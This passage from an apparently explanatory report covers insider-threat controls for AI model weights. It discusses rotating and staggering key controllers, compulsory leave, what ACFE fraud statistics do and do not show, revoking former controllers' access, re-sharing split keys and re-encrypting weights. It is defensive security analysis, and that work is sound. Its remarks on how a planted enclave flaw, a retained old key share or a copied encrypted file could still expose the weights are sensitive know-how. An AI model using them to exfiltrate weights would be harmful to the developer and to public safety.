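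The company should also avoid replacing all its controllers at once, even though doing so makes the arithmetic simple. Under the Department of Defense rules, two people whose background investigations are unfinished may not form a two-person team. A company could similarly refuse to count two new controllers as the two approvers for a change. Staggered terms would leave enough experienced people for each newcomer to work with.

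The evidence for rotation comes mainly from research on fraud. In the 2026 ACFE survey, 27% of victim organizations had job rotation or compulsory leave, which are a single category in the survey. Their median loss was $65,000, compared with $128,000 for the rest, and the frauds against them lasted eight months rather than 12.

The survey does not establish that rotation halves losses, because organisations that take fraud seriously probably adopt many measures together, and a simple comparison for one measure also picks up the effects of the others. All 18 measures in the survey were associated with lower losses. A written code of conduct was associated with a 50% reduction, slightly more than rotation was, and a document can hardly have had that effect alone. Organisations with at least 100 employees were also four times as likely as smaller ones to use rotation or compulsory leave (32%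 against 8%), although median losses differed too little by size to explain the lower losses associated with rotation.

The survey also covers only discovered frauds. If rotation exposes small frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, it adds small losses to the data and lowers the median, even if the large frauds are as costly as before. And because every organisation in the survey was a victim, the figures can't show whether rotation makes fraud less common.

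Other findings fit the idea that time in a job matters. Fraudsters with less than a year at their organisation caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those with more than ten years, though people who stay longer also tend to hold more senior posts. The median loss was $250,000 where the fraudster had refused to take holidays, according to ACFE.

Holidays are less likely to expose the theft of weights than embezzlement. Embezzlers avoid taking time off because many frauds need constant attention. Someone who covers one missing payment with the next has to be there when the next one arrives, and a colleague who takes over for two weeks will probably see the gap. But a flaw planted in the enclave needs no further attention, and a controller can finish a theft before going on holiday. Finding the theft after eight months instead of 12 would help little, because the thief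 would already have taken a copy.

Compulsory leave is still worthwhile because it costs little and adds few people to the group. The company could suspend the absent controller's authority for two weeks and have a colleague rebuild the current enclave image, compare its fingerprint with the approved one and ask for the reason behind every exception in the policy. This check would find a careless mistake or a crude change but would probably miss a well-hidden flaw, which only a slow reading of the code is likely to reveal.

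### When a controller's term ends

Rotation makes the company safer only if former controllers lose the power to change the policy. Under the PRP, a person's certification ends automatically when they move to a job that doesn't require it. Companies are often less strict with people who change teams, because a former controller is useful in an emergency and nobody wants to seem distrustful. After five two-year terms, a company that never revoked that power would have 30 people able to change the policy instead of six.

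When a controller leaves, the company needs to close their accounts, which CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* lists as a separate item among its 16 practices. It also needs to look for accounts, access tokens and automatic jobs that the controller set up, because the saboteurs whom Bunn and Sagan discuss had often created their own ways in without their employers' knowledge. The key-management system must also reject anything signed with the controller's old key. If the person is leaving unhappily, the company should do this before telling them.

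A company can issue new shares of a split key without changing the key itself. In the version where two points determine a line, the company draws a different line that crosses the axis at the same height and gives each current holder a point on it. A former holder's old share then reveals nothing about the key when combined with a new share. But two former holders who kept their old shares can still draw the old line and find the key.

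The safer course is to encrypt the weights again with a new key, then destroy the old key and every file it protected. But the company can destroy only the copies it knows about. If a former controller kept the old key and an outsider copied the old encrypted file, the two of them can still decrypt that version of the model.
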